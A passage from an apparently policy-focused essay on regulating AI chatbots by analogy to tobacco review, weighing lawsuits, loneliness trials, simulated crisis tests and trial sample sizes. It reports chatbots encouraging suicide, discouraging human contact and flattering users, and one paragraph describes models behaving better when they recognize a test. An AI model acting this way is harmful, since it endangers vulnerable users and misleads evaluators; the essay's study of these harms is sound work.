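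The evidence of harm to isolated people is weaker than for the other groups. Dohnány and colleagues cite two studies from OpenAI and MIT in which heavy users were lonelier, more isolated and more emotionally dependent. The most isolated participants accounted for much of the pattern. Chatbots may make isolated people lonelier, the loneliest people may use chatbots the most, or both.

OpenAI's figure for emotional attachment is closer to what a regulator needs, because it is meant to exclude ordinary warmth and count only attachment that comes at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations. But the company's software assesses this from the conversation alone, which may not show whether a widower who talks to ChatGPT every evening has given up seeing his friends or had none left to see.

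Simulated tests suggest that some isolated users also get worse replies. In the Singapore study, elderly bereaved characters received more messages that discouraged human contact. In the worst combination, a simulated widow with a suicide plan talked to Character.AI's "Bully Cheerleader", and the chats averaged 33.4 instances of harmful behavior each. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues likewise found that models tended to do worse with elderly users. An authorization rule that protected only minors would not cover these people.

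### What the lawsuits can establish

The two best-known cases concern teenage boys. In August 2025 a California family sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged 16-year-old Adam Raine to take his own life. Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, described earlier, ended in a settlement, which does not establish that the company was at fault.

*Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports on a newer case, in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

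The state attorneys general object to OpenAI's safety claims, including the ratings that presented its app as suitable from age 12 or 13. A state could probably win on that point without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. A victory would punish the company for misleading parents, but a regulator would learn little from it about how many children the product harms.

A case report with an authentic chat log can prove that a chatbot sent a dangerous message, that a safeguard failed, and that both happened before the injury. It can also suggest a mechanism for researchers to test. But it can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. If ChatGPT had not existed, Sophie Rottenberg might have confided in her therapist, or she might have told no one.

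Doctors sometimes identify a cause from case reports alone. They linked the drug thalidomide to severe limb defects in newborns around 1961, partly because such defects were otherwise so rare that a cluster stood out. Suicide and psychosis are far more common, so among a billion people, even a large number of cases could occur by coincidence.

### Counting deaths when the cause is unknown

To turn these cases into an estimate, a regulator would first need a background rate. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 90,000 of a billion ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year even if the product had no effect on anyone. If ChatGPT raised or lowered that number by 1%, there would be 900 more or 900 fewer deaths a year, and the lawsuits filed so far are compatible with either.

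A comparison group would help tell them apart. Its members would need to resemble ChatGPT's users in age, health and loneliness but use the chatbot less or not at all. Worldwide averages are a poor substitute because people who confide in a chatbot differ from people who don't.

The third missing number is the count of crises that a chatbot averted. Dohnány and colleagues note that some users report fewer suicidal thoughts after using chatbots. Averted suicides don't lead to lawsuits and rarely make the news, so lawsuits and press reports mainly record harms. The companies hold records that could help count both harms and averted crises, but their own review is limited. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to read.

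The invented chatbot from the earlier example shows how much these gaps matter. Its ten million users gained 10,000 healthy years in total and lost 4,000 to dependence. Suppose 500 of them die by suicide after discussing suicide with the chatbot, each losing 50 healthy years. The causal share is the fraction of those people who would have lived if the chatbot had not been on sale.

| Causal share | Deaths caused | Net effect in healthy years |
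|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +6,000 |
| 10% | 50 | +3,500 |
| 20% | 100 | +1,000 |
| 24% | 120 | 0 |
| 40% | 200 | −4,000 |

Without knowing the causal share, the regulator could be unable to decide even if it knew every other number exactly. Deaths prevented by the chatbot would change the answer just as much. If the causal share were 40% but the chatbot also prevented 100 suicides, the result would again be +1,000.

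When the causal share is unknown, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Under wording like that of section 910(c), a maker that could not show the share was below 24% would probably lose. In a lawsuit, the family would have the burden and would lose because the share was unknown.

Tobacco regulators avoid some of this difficulty by measuring chemicals, so the FDA could estimate Juul's cancer risk without waiting for users to fall ill. Regulators could use crisis tests like the Singapore study's in a similar way, by running them before a chatbot goes on sale. But nobody knows how much a harmful reply raises a person's risk of suicide, so regulators can't yet convert a test score into healthy years of life.

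A regulator could still use the scores to compare products. It could cap harmful replies in a standard crisis test without knowing the causal share, as long as it accepted that encouraging suicidal people to harm themselves is dangerous. The comparison also matters when a regulator considers refusing a product. If it refused one of the safer general-purpose chatbots because the maker could not rule out a few deaths, while products like Replika stayed on sale, some people in crisis would probably end up talking to a less safe chatbot.

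## Benefits, and what would count as the equivalent of quitting smoking

A person who leaves Replika for a safer chatbot is somewhat like a smoker who switches to e-cigarettes. Switching makes the public health standard workable for tobacco. Smoking kills more than seven million people a year worldwide, so replacing it is by far the largest benefit a nicotine product can offer. The regulator also knows what would happen otherwise, since most smokers who don't switch will keep smoking. And researchers can count the people who switch by asking them whether they still smoke and checking their answers with a breath test.

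Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, provides the best current estimate of how often e-cigarettes produce this result. Its *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking*, updated in August 2026, covers 80 studies with 29,861 adult smokers. Of every 100 people who try to quit with nicotine e-cigarettes, 8 to 10 stop smoking for at least six months. The figure is 6 with nicotine patches, gum and similar products, and 5 with counseling alone or no support.

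Cochrane is confident that e-cigarettes help more people quit smoking than nicotine replacement does. It is less sure how they compare with no support, because participants knew which treatment they were getting. A pharmacist quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Vapes more effective than other smoking cessation methods, Cochrane review finds* says the review does not show that vaping beats the best form of nicotine replacement, which combines a patch with a faster-acting product.

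These rates are far below the 38% to 52% among Juul's customers, but they still matter. If each quitter gains five healthy years, as in the earlier invented example, three to five extra quitters per 100 smokers gain 15 to 25 healthy years in total. In Cochrane's *Vapes help more people quit smoking than other methods*, the review's lead author, Nicola Lindson, calls smoking "the most important comparison to make" for people who still smoke, but chatbots have no such obvious comparison.

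### What the user would otherwise have done

Researchers at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks (UBC News, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Some texted a fellow student they didn't know, some chatted with "Sam", an AI designed to be a caring friend, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal.

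Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam, the chatbot, reduced loneliness no more than journaling did, but students were in a less negative mood after chatting than after journaling. A company could therefore use this trial to claim a benefit by comparing the chatbot with journaling and measuring mood, even though a critic could cite the same data to show that the chatbot did worse than a stranger at reducing loneliness.

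The main evidence in favor of companions is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024). In one of its experiments, chatting with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person, and better than watching YouTube. Knowledge at Wharton reports that a friendly, empathetic version of the chatbot had the largest effect, while one instructed to be useless had none.

In a longer experiment, people chatted with a companion every day for a week and felt less lonely after each chat, though how much less is unclear. One of the researchers, writing in To Vima, gives an average drop of 16 points on a 100-point scale, but the 2024 version of the paper estimates about 7.6 points, from a starting average of about 37.

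These findings are compatible with the Canadian ones because the two teams measured different things. One asked people how lonely they felt just before and after a chat, and the other asked students how lonely they felt in general, two weeks into the study. A nicotine patch can relieve a craving for an evening, but Cochrane counts people as having quit only if they are still not smoking after six months.

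Results differ with other comparators. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers randomly assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants and found no overall difference in loneliness or in people's relationships. A month after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. But with about 90 people in each group, the researchers could reliably detect only fairly large effects.

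PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* reports a better result from a randomized trial with students. The comparison group had access to ordinary counseling and health education. But the Replika group followed a detailed plan of deep conversations and psychological assessments, which most people who download the app would not do.

The same product can pass or fail depending on whom it attracts, because its effect depends on what its users would otherwise be doing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a companion app has a million users. Over a year, a person who uses it gains 0.002 healthy years if they would otherwise have been alone and loses 0.006 if they would otherwise have been seeing a friend. It makes no difference if they would otherwise have been scrolling through social media.

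| Would otherwise be alone | Would otherwise be on social media | Would otherwise see a friend | Net effect in healthy years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 10% | +800 |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 50% | 20% | 30% | −800 |

The app is the same in every row. To know which row applies, the maker would need to find out what users would have done without the app, and the users may not know.

Isolated people may benefit more, since they have less human contact to lose. Elizabeth Dunn, senior author of the Canadian study, suggests that companions could be valuable for some elderly adults, who have fewer chances to meet people than students do. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) mentions a New York pilot program in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. That is encouraging, but a before-and-after result can't separate the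 chatbot's effect from the effect of joining a program.

Some users would otherwise be talking to a worse chatbot. Those who switch to a better one are as easy to count as smokers who switch products, and the difference in safety can be large, as the Singapore crisis tests showed. Researchers know roughly how many years of life smokers lose, but nobody knows whether a year on Character.AI harms the average user, or by how much.

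A worse chatbot is also a poor comparator because approval becomes easier when the products already on sale are more dangerous. The FDA has to accept this for cigarettes because Congress barred it from banning them. A legislature writing a chatbot law could instead let the regulator remove the worst products.

### Recovery from depression

Helping someone recover from depression is probably the closest a chatbot can come to helping someone quit smoking. Depression does serious harm, and clinicians can measure it with standard questionnaires, so they can count the people who recover.

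The best-known trial is *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), in which Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by a team at Dartmouth College. They randomly assigned 210 people with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to four weeks with Therabot or to a waiting list. Among Therabot users, symptoms fell by an average of 51% in those with depression and 31% in those with anxiety. Some of this improvement would have happened anyway, but Therabot users improved much more than people on the waiting list.

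Comparing Therabot with a waiting list approximates comparing it with no help, which is what many people with depression get. The trial does not show how Therabot compares with a therapist, so a patient who gave up good therapy for it might end up worse off. The result also does not apply to ChatGPT or Replika, because neither was built for treatment and Therabot's developers monitored its conversations.

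Before trials like this one, people often cited a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, in which 3% said the app had halted their suicidal thoughts. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it had no comparison group and involved a version of the app that ran on technology older than ChatGPT.

### A month of daily conversations

The largest trial of ordinary chatbots found harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a random half of 12,365 adults in France to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual.

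The people who talked to AI became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives, and they ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov adds that they spent less time with friends and family, even though they rated the conversations as enjoyable. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that talking to an AI might prolong rumination and make someone a little less inclined to go out or call a friend.

This is strong evidence because people were randomly assigned and the comparison was a realistic one, with people's normal lives. But a trial with more than 6,000 people in each group can detect a difference as small as a twentieth of a standard deviation, so a statistically clear harm could still be small. The participants also talked to AI because researchers asked them to, and people who seek out a chatbot may get more from it or be more vulnerable to it.

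Some of the harm may also have come from dwelling on personal problems every day, with or without an AI. A third group that wrote about the same problems in a diary could have tested this.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied both the topic and the chatbot's personality. They adjusted the internal workings of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single conversation and came back a month later.

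People found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones, by 11 points out of 100 in the first session but only 4 by the twentieth. Users of the warm versions also grew more attached to them. They were sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion in the future than users of the cold versions, by about 6 points each. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

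The warm versions did not improve emotional or social health. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way, which is small enough to rule out a large benefit.

People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, but no worse than people who had talked to the AI only once. The second finding fits poorly with the French result. The French trial is better evidence on this point, because Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to have one conversation or a month of them.

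A third large trial can't show whether chatbots help or harm, because everyone in it used ChatGPT. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and MIT, recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. By the end, participants were on average less lonely but also socialized less, and either change could be due to the time of year.

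The first version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported that voice users were slightly less lonely than text users. The revised version reports no significant effect of either voice or topic on loneliness or socializing.

### Heavy use and loneliness

The OpenAI and MIT trial is also one source of the finding, mentioned earlier, that heavy users are lonelier and more dependent. This finding is only a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the mode and the topic but let participants decide how long to talk.

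The trial's "heavy" users also spent very little time with the chatbot. Fang and colleagues report that participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about people who spend whole evenings with a chatbot.

Longer studies give some idea of whether loneliness comes before chatbot use or after it. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who used chatbots more for company later became more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. Chatbot use did not predict later change on a broader measure of social connection, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. The researchers caution that these analyses were exploratory, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to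 chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and followed up about a year later. People who used it more for companionship had less contact with other people, and this predicted lower well-being. But only 439 answered the second survey. The study corrected for this statistically, though no correction can fully make up for losing 63% of the sample. People may also turn to a chatbot after losing touch with friends for other reasons, such as moving to a new city.

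*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Reddit posts instead of surveys. The researchers matched 1,984 people who wrote about "my Replika" with people who had posted similarly but discussed general-purpose chatbots, voice assistants or no AI at all. They compared how each group's language changed between the year before and the year after a person's first post about Replika, or an equivalent date for the comparison groups. Signs of loneliness and suicidal thinking increased among Replika users relative to all three comparison groups. The result for anxiety depended on the comparison group and the method.

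This design controls for fixed differences between people, such as a lifelong tendency to depression, but not for events that coincide with starting to use Replika. A bereavement could lead someone both to download Replika and to write about loneliness. The increase is also relative. Loneliness in the Replika users' posts barely changed, and most of the gap arose because it fell in the other groups. That could still be harm if the Replika users' loneliness would otherwise have fallen too.

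A regulator should give the most weight to the randomized trials. They provide little evidence that companionship from an ordinary chatbot makes people less lonely for more than a short time, and the French trial suggests that it makes them lonelier. None of the trials lasted more than about a month, and none included children.

### Flattery and the people around the user

Some benefits that users report may harm others. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter people and agree with them too much. The 11 models tested endorsed what users had done 49% more often than human advisers did. The study also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were wrong in a dispute. When other readers had agreed that the writer was wrong, the models still took the writer's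 side 51% of the time.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute and read either a flattering reply or one that said they were at fault. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. Flattery made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or make amends. Their willingness fell by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and by 10% in the real ones.

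The real conflicts are the better guide, so the effect of one conversation is probably modest. Cheng and colleagues also measured what people intended to do, and some may have apologized later. But people often ask chatbots for this kind of advice, so the effects could build up.

Much of this harm would fall on people who never used the chatbot, such as a sister who doesn't get an apology. A test of net population effect would include this harm, as it includes harm from second-hand smoke, but a test based on the user's own health would mostly miss it.

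Participants trusted the flattering replies more and rated them as better. The French participants enjoyed their conversations but became lonelier. Both findings are good reasons not to accept user satisfaction as proof of benefit. Telling people that a reply came from an AI didn't weaken the effect of flattery, so the disclosures that many state laws require are unlikely to solve the problem.

### Benefits outside health

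Most people use general-purpose chatbots for work, study and everyday tasks, and a health-only test would count few of the benefits of those uses. Since the trials above found few health gains from ordinary chatbots, a strict health-only test could keep ChatGPT off the market.

If the legislature told the regulator to count every benefit, the regulator could use money as a common unit. In *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, the public registration of the French trial, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) planned to measure how much people would have to be paid to give up personal use of AI for a week.

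Suppose the answer for a general-purpose chatbot is $10 a week, or $520 a year, and the regulator values a healthy year at $100,000. For the invented chatbot with ten million users, that adds the equivalent of 52,000 healthy years, raising the total from +1,000 to +53,000. The chatbot would pass even if it caused 1,000 deaths instead of 100. If benefits were counted this way, a popular product would almost never fail the review, so the review would protect almost nobody.

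The payment is also a bad measure of benefit for people who are dependent. A heavy smoker might demand a lot of money to go a week without cigarettes, and nobody would count that as a benefit of smoking. The payment also overstates what one company contributes, because a student who lost access to ChatGPT could do the same homework with Gemini.

A legislature that is mainly worried about children could instead require authorization only for the version of a chatbot offered to minors. This would leave adults free to use chatbots for work. OpenAI already has a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers, so the regulator would have a distinct product to examine.

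But education is one of the main benefits for teenagers, so a health-only test would still leave out much of the value. Choosing a comparator would also be awkward. Many teenagers could get the adult version by giving a false age, and almost any teen version would look good compared with that, including one that did more harm than no chatbot at all. This approach would also not help adults in distress.

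### Authorizing features instead of whole products

The regulator could instead exempt the general-purpose chatbot and require authorization only for features that encourage a relationship, such as a romantic persona or pleas for the user not to leave. It would compare the chatbot with the feature to the same chatbot without it. Both versions could help with algebra equally well, so the regulator would not need to estimate the value of homework help. The FDA's added-benefit test for flavors works similarly.

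Unlike a law on companion apps, this would reach most social use. Kirk and colleagues found that, among British adults who had turned to AI for company or emotional support, 68% had used general-purpose products and 5% companion apps.

Existing trials suggest that a feature test could give clear answers. The relationship-seeking style that Kirk and colleagues tested would probably fail, since it increased attachment without making the chatbot more helpful or its users healthier. Memory of past conversations, which they also assigned at random, had almost no effect on well-being or attachment, so it would be easier to approve. Flattery would probably fail too, but a friendly tone might pass, because Cheng and colleagues found that it did not affect people's willingness to apologize.

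A rule would need to limit how relationship-seeking a chatbot can be, as well as which kinds of chatbot are allowed. In the British trial, people became most attached to a moderately relationship-seeking chatbot. They liked the most intense one less and became less attached to it. The typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment. A ban on only the most extreme companions could therefore miss the designs that people become most attached to.

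Companies could reasonably object that a chatbot's warmth comes from training and isn't a separate part like a menthol pod, so reducing it might unintentionally change other behavior. Features can also interact. Memory may be harmless in a coding assistant but make a romantic persona much harder to leave, so the regulator would sometimes have to test combinations. And a user can ask a plain chatbot to act like a girlfriend, so the company would have to show how its product responds to such requests as well as how it behaves by default.

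A feature test also doesn't check whether the basic chatbot is safe. If a plain version with no persona or memory gives a suicidal person dangerous advice, a warmer version may do the same, and comparing the two would not reveal the problem. The regulator would still need a limit on harmful replies in a crisis that applies to the whole product.

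## The studies and data an application would need

The maker would have to supply the evidence whether a regulator reviewed whole chatbots or single features. The FDA's 2021 rule on tobacco applications provides a good starting list of what to require. Besides the studies of health risks, use and perception described earlier, the rule requires a tobacco company to report unfavorable findings, to compare using the product with quitting and with never using tobacco, and to combine all of this into one assessment of the effect on the whole population.

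A chatbot maker could answer similar questions with the file below. "Release" means the point at which the general public can use the product.

| Question | Study | Who holds the data | Possible before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the chatbot reply safely to children and to people in crisis? | Behavior tests with simulated users | The maker and outside testers | Yes |
| Does using it change loneliness, depression or time with other people? | Randomized trial | The researchers who run it | Yes, for adult volunteers over a few months |
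| Which features make people attached or dependent? | Trial that turns features on or off at random | The maker | Short-term effects only |
| Who would start using it, and for what? | Surveys of non-users | A survey company or public agency | Intentions only |
| What happens to people in the year or two after they start? | Cohort of new users, with a comparison group | Outside researchers, using the maker's records | No |
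| How many people use it, at what ages and for what purposes? | The product's own records | The maker | No |
| Does it change rates of suicide attempts, psychosis or death? | Use records linked to health records | The maker, hospitals, insurers and death registries | No |
| Does it do more good than harm overall? | Population model that combines the other results | The maker and the regulator | Provisional estimate only |

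A small developer that builds a companion app on another company's model could not afford all of these studies. The FDA lets tobacco companies rely on published research, or on studies of another product if the results also apply to theirs. A chatbot regulator could accept a trial of the underlying model on the same condition. The regulator should probably still require new behavior tests, because an app's characters and instructions can change how the model replies.

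### Testing replies with simulated users

Behavior tests, in which one language model plays the user and another judges the chatbot's replies, are the cheapest part of the application. A regulator could add new scenarios after each serious incident by varying the age, sex and income of the person involved, as Archiwaranguprok and colleagues did with reported cases. Simulation is especially useful for minors, because researchers should not expose a suicidal 14-year-old to an untested chatbot. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a model plays an adolescent for up to 20 exchanges and adapts each message to the chatbot's last reply.

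A test needs enough chats to detect harmful replies that are rare. In the Singapore crisis test, Liao and colleagues ran ten chats for each combination of product, character and stage of crisis. If none of ten chats contains a harmful reply, the true rate could still be as high as 26%. With larger numbers, finding no harmful replies in *n* chats rules out a rate above about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. So 3,000 chats without a harmful reply would rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000. A regulator could reasonably ask for that many, since simulated chats cost little.

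But those rates describe simulated users, and real ones behave differently. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people and simulated users do the same retail tasks, such as returning an order, with the help of an AI agent. On tasks where the agent succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39% with Americans. On the hardest tasks, where it had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded 31% of the time with real ones. Changing the model that played the user moved the overall success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated users predicted results especially poorly for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

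Better models may not close this gap. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people and found that more capable models did not necessarily imitate people more faithfully. The simulated users also gave uniformly more positive feedback than the real people did.

Both studies concern customer service, and the gap could be larger or smaller for a person in distress. This is hard to check because there is no agreed standard of realism for simulated users. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes a safety test for mental health conversations, notes that clinicians know how people talk in therapy, but people usually write to chatbots much more directly. The *SAFE-Teen* researchers chose their simulator after four clinicians compared two candidates using only ten conversations.

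Simulated users are more reliable when a regulator uses them to rank products. For *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four models, then repeated the experiment with a simulated copy of each person. The copies reproduced the overall ranking of the models, but they predicted individual preferences poorly and talked about different topics. The study measured which models people liked, so someone would still need to run a similar study of safety. A maker with an earlier product could also compare its simulated users with real conversations from that product, using a method like the one in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026).

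A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a tool that measures how easily models can tell a particular test from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined 37 open models and found that a model's ability to recognize a test can be a poor guide to whether it behaves differently as a result, so recognition alone doesn't invalidate a score. A regulator should measure the change in behavior directly, by running each scenario in an obviously artificial version and a realistic one. If the replies are worse in the realistic version, the test score is too high. After release, the regulator could also compare the scores with replies in real conversations on the same subjects.

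Testers should use the public version of a chatbot. In a comment to the FDA, Stanford HAI (2025) and scholars from two other universities explain that researchers usually test a model through its interface for software developers. The public version may have memory, selectable personas and more frequent updates, so results from the developers' version may not predict its behavior well. The scholars want companies to give outside testers access to the public version. They also warn that such tests measure how a model behaves and cannot support claims about patients' health, which require studies of people.

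### How many people a study needs

The size of a trial depends mostly on the smallest difference it has to detect. Researchers usually plan for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power, and accept a 5% chance of reporting one when there is none. For a measure such as loneliness, this gives:

*People per group = 15.7 ÷ (difference in standard deviations)²*

A standard deviation measures how much people vary. To detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, a study needs about 1,570 people per group. With a difference this small, a person picked at random from the better-off group would score better than one from the other group only 53% of the time. It could still matter for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

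For a rare event, the number depends on the rates in the two groups:

*People per group = 7.85 × (first rate + second rate) ÷ (difference between the rates)²*

| What the study must detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| Well-being difference of 0.3 standard deviations | 175 |
| Well-being difference of 0.1 standard deviations | 1,570 |
| Well-being difference of 0.05 standard deviations | 6,280 |
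| Severe event rising from 1 to 2 per 10,000 | 235,000 |
| Suicide rising by 10% from 9 per 100,000 a year | 18 million |

These figures assume that everyone finishes the study. If a fifth of participants drop out, a trial that needs 1,570 people per group must start with about 1,960. Measuring people beforehand reduces the number needed. If scores at the start and end have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the starting score cuts the 1,570 to about 800, before allowing for dropout.

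A regulator that wanted separate answers for adults, minors and people with a history of mental illness would need a full-sized trial of each group. Such trials would be feasible for measuring well-being but not severe events.

Surveys of non-users also need large samples. Each survey would need about 8,200 people to detect a one-year rise from 5% to 6% in the share who have started using a chatbot for company. The National Youth Tobacco Survey reached nearly three times that many students in 2025, so adding a few questions about chatbots to a survey of that size would be enough.

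### Trials when most people already use chatbots

A trial of a new medicine compares people who take it with people who don't. For chatbots, the pool of non-users is shrinking. About half of American adults already use one, according to a Pew survey cited in *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a technology commission of the Virginia legislature. Many adults still don't, but people who have avoided chatbots for four years are probably too different from typical users to make a good comparison group.

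Researchers can instead take chatbots away from people who already use them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person.

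Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Some said that during the break they asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally get from AI. If that explains the result, a regulator who studied only companionship would miss part of the harm.

The effect is uncertain, though, and the reported statistics suggest it could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations. All participants knew which group they were in, and 86% of the 14-day group finished the study, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The researchers got similar results after correcting for dropouts. They recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users.

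Stopping also doesn't exactly reverse the effects of starting. A person who lost touch with friends over two years of heavy use may not get them back in two weeks. But this design makes trials with teenagers more acceptable, because asking those who already use chatbots to take a break, with their parents' consent, carries much less risk than assigning teenagers to an untested companion app.

People also use several chatbots at once, which makes the effect of any one chatbot harder to detect. If a chatbot changes well-being by 0.1 standard deviations, but 40% of the comparison group use a rival with the same effect, the measurable difference shrinks to 0.06 standard deviations. The trial then needs about 4,360 people per group instead of 1,570. Blocking rivals helps, but Zhao and colleagues also had to ask people what they had used, because their extension could not have detected a rival's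 phone app.

The simplest study for an application about one product would randomize features inside it. A company could give a persona or a daily reward to a random tenth of its consenting users, much as Kirk and colleagues randomly varied a model's warmth in the British trial. If the groups are large, they will use rival products to about the same extent, so the difference in outcomes between them comes from the feature. Measuring the harm from chatbots as a category would still require a separate study, which the makers could fund jointly.

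A harder problem is that the main trials last only two to four weeks, while dependence or the loss of friends could take years to develop. A regulator could require makers to keep following trial participants after authorization. In the British trial, 89% of participants completed all four weeks, but keeping people in a study for a year is harder. A study that lost 63% of its participants, as *Living with AI Companions* did, would have to start with about 4,200 people per group to finish with 1,570.

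Early warning signs could help while the long studies run. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) points to one from the 28-day study by OpenAI and MIT, in which participants shifted toward AI as a source of emotional support. The study had no group without ChatGPT, so something else may have caused the shift, and nobody has yet shown that people who shift this way are worse off a year later. Until someone does, a regulator could treat the shift as a reason to investigate further but not as proof of harm.

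### Questions that only release can answer

Before release, a maker could show that its chatbot replied safely in tests and that a few thousand adult volunteers were no worse off after some months. It could not show how many people would adopt it, how they would use it at home, or how it would affect them over several years. It also could not measure rare, severe harms, because that could take a trial with 235,000 people in each group, which is close to a public launch.

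Uptake can't be known in advance because, as Juul's surveys illustrated, stated intentions predict behavior badly. Patterns of use are just as hard to guess. Only 3.2% of the conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected were about relationships or personal reflection, but about 80% of their participants had used AI socially at some point. A maker should therefore report both how many people use its product for companionship and what share of conversations involve that use. It should break down both figures by age and hours of use, because averages don't show how the heaviest users behave.

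Staged release would let the regulator learn about these things while fewer people are at risk. The maker could start with 10,000 adults, then admit 300,000, and open the product to everyone only if the results at each stage were acceptable. If more people wanted access than a stage allowed, a lottery could decide who got in first. Researchers would survey all applicants before the lottery and follow the winners and those still waiting. This would give them a cohort of new users with a fair comparison group, which ordinary cohort studies lack.

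Some lottery winners would never use the product, which would make its effects harder to detect. If only half the winners used it, a rise from 1 to 2 severe events per 10,000 users would appear as a rise from 1 to 1.5 per 10,000 winners. Detecting that smaller rise would take about 785,000 people per group.

If no event occurred among 300,000 users, the rule used for simulated chats would rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000. But a rate of 1 in 100,000 would still mean 10,000 people among a billion users. The rule works only for events that would not occur without the chatbot, or that investigators can trace to it. About 27 of every 300,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, so a regulator would expect to see suicides among users even if the chatbot caused none.

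For suicide and psychosis, the regulator would need to link chatbot use to health records and compare rates. A 10% change in suicides would be hard to detect even among users of the largest products. Hospital visits for self-harm are more common, so they are more practical to study. If 200 in 100,000 people made such a visit each year, detecting a 10% rise would take about 820,000 people per group. A general-purpose chatbot could have that many users in a single country, but most companion apps could not.

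Section 910(c) puts the burden of proof on the maker, and the tobacco law treats a product in a test market as a new product, which already needs an order. A chatbot law with the same wording would require evidence that the maker could get only by releasing the chatbot, which it could not do without an order. To allow that release, the legislature would have to create a provisional authorization with a limit on the number of users and an end date.

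### Getting access to private conversations

Chatbot makers would hold much of the evidence. JCOTS complains of an "information asymmetry", in which technology companies guard their data and test reports while governments and independent researchers gather information slowly and indirectly. It also finds that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing and incident reporting.

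Companies have good reason to protect conversations, since people tell chatbots about affairs, illnesses and crimes. Removing names isn't enough to make such a conversation anonymous, because a description of someone's job, town and divorce may identify them.

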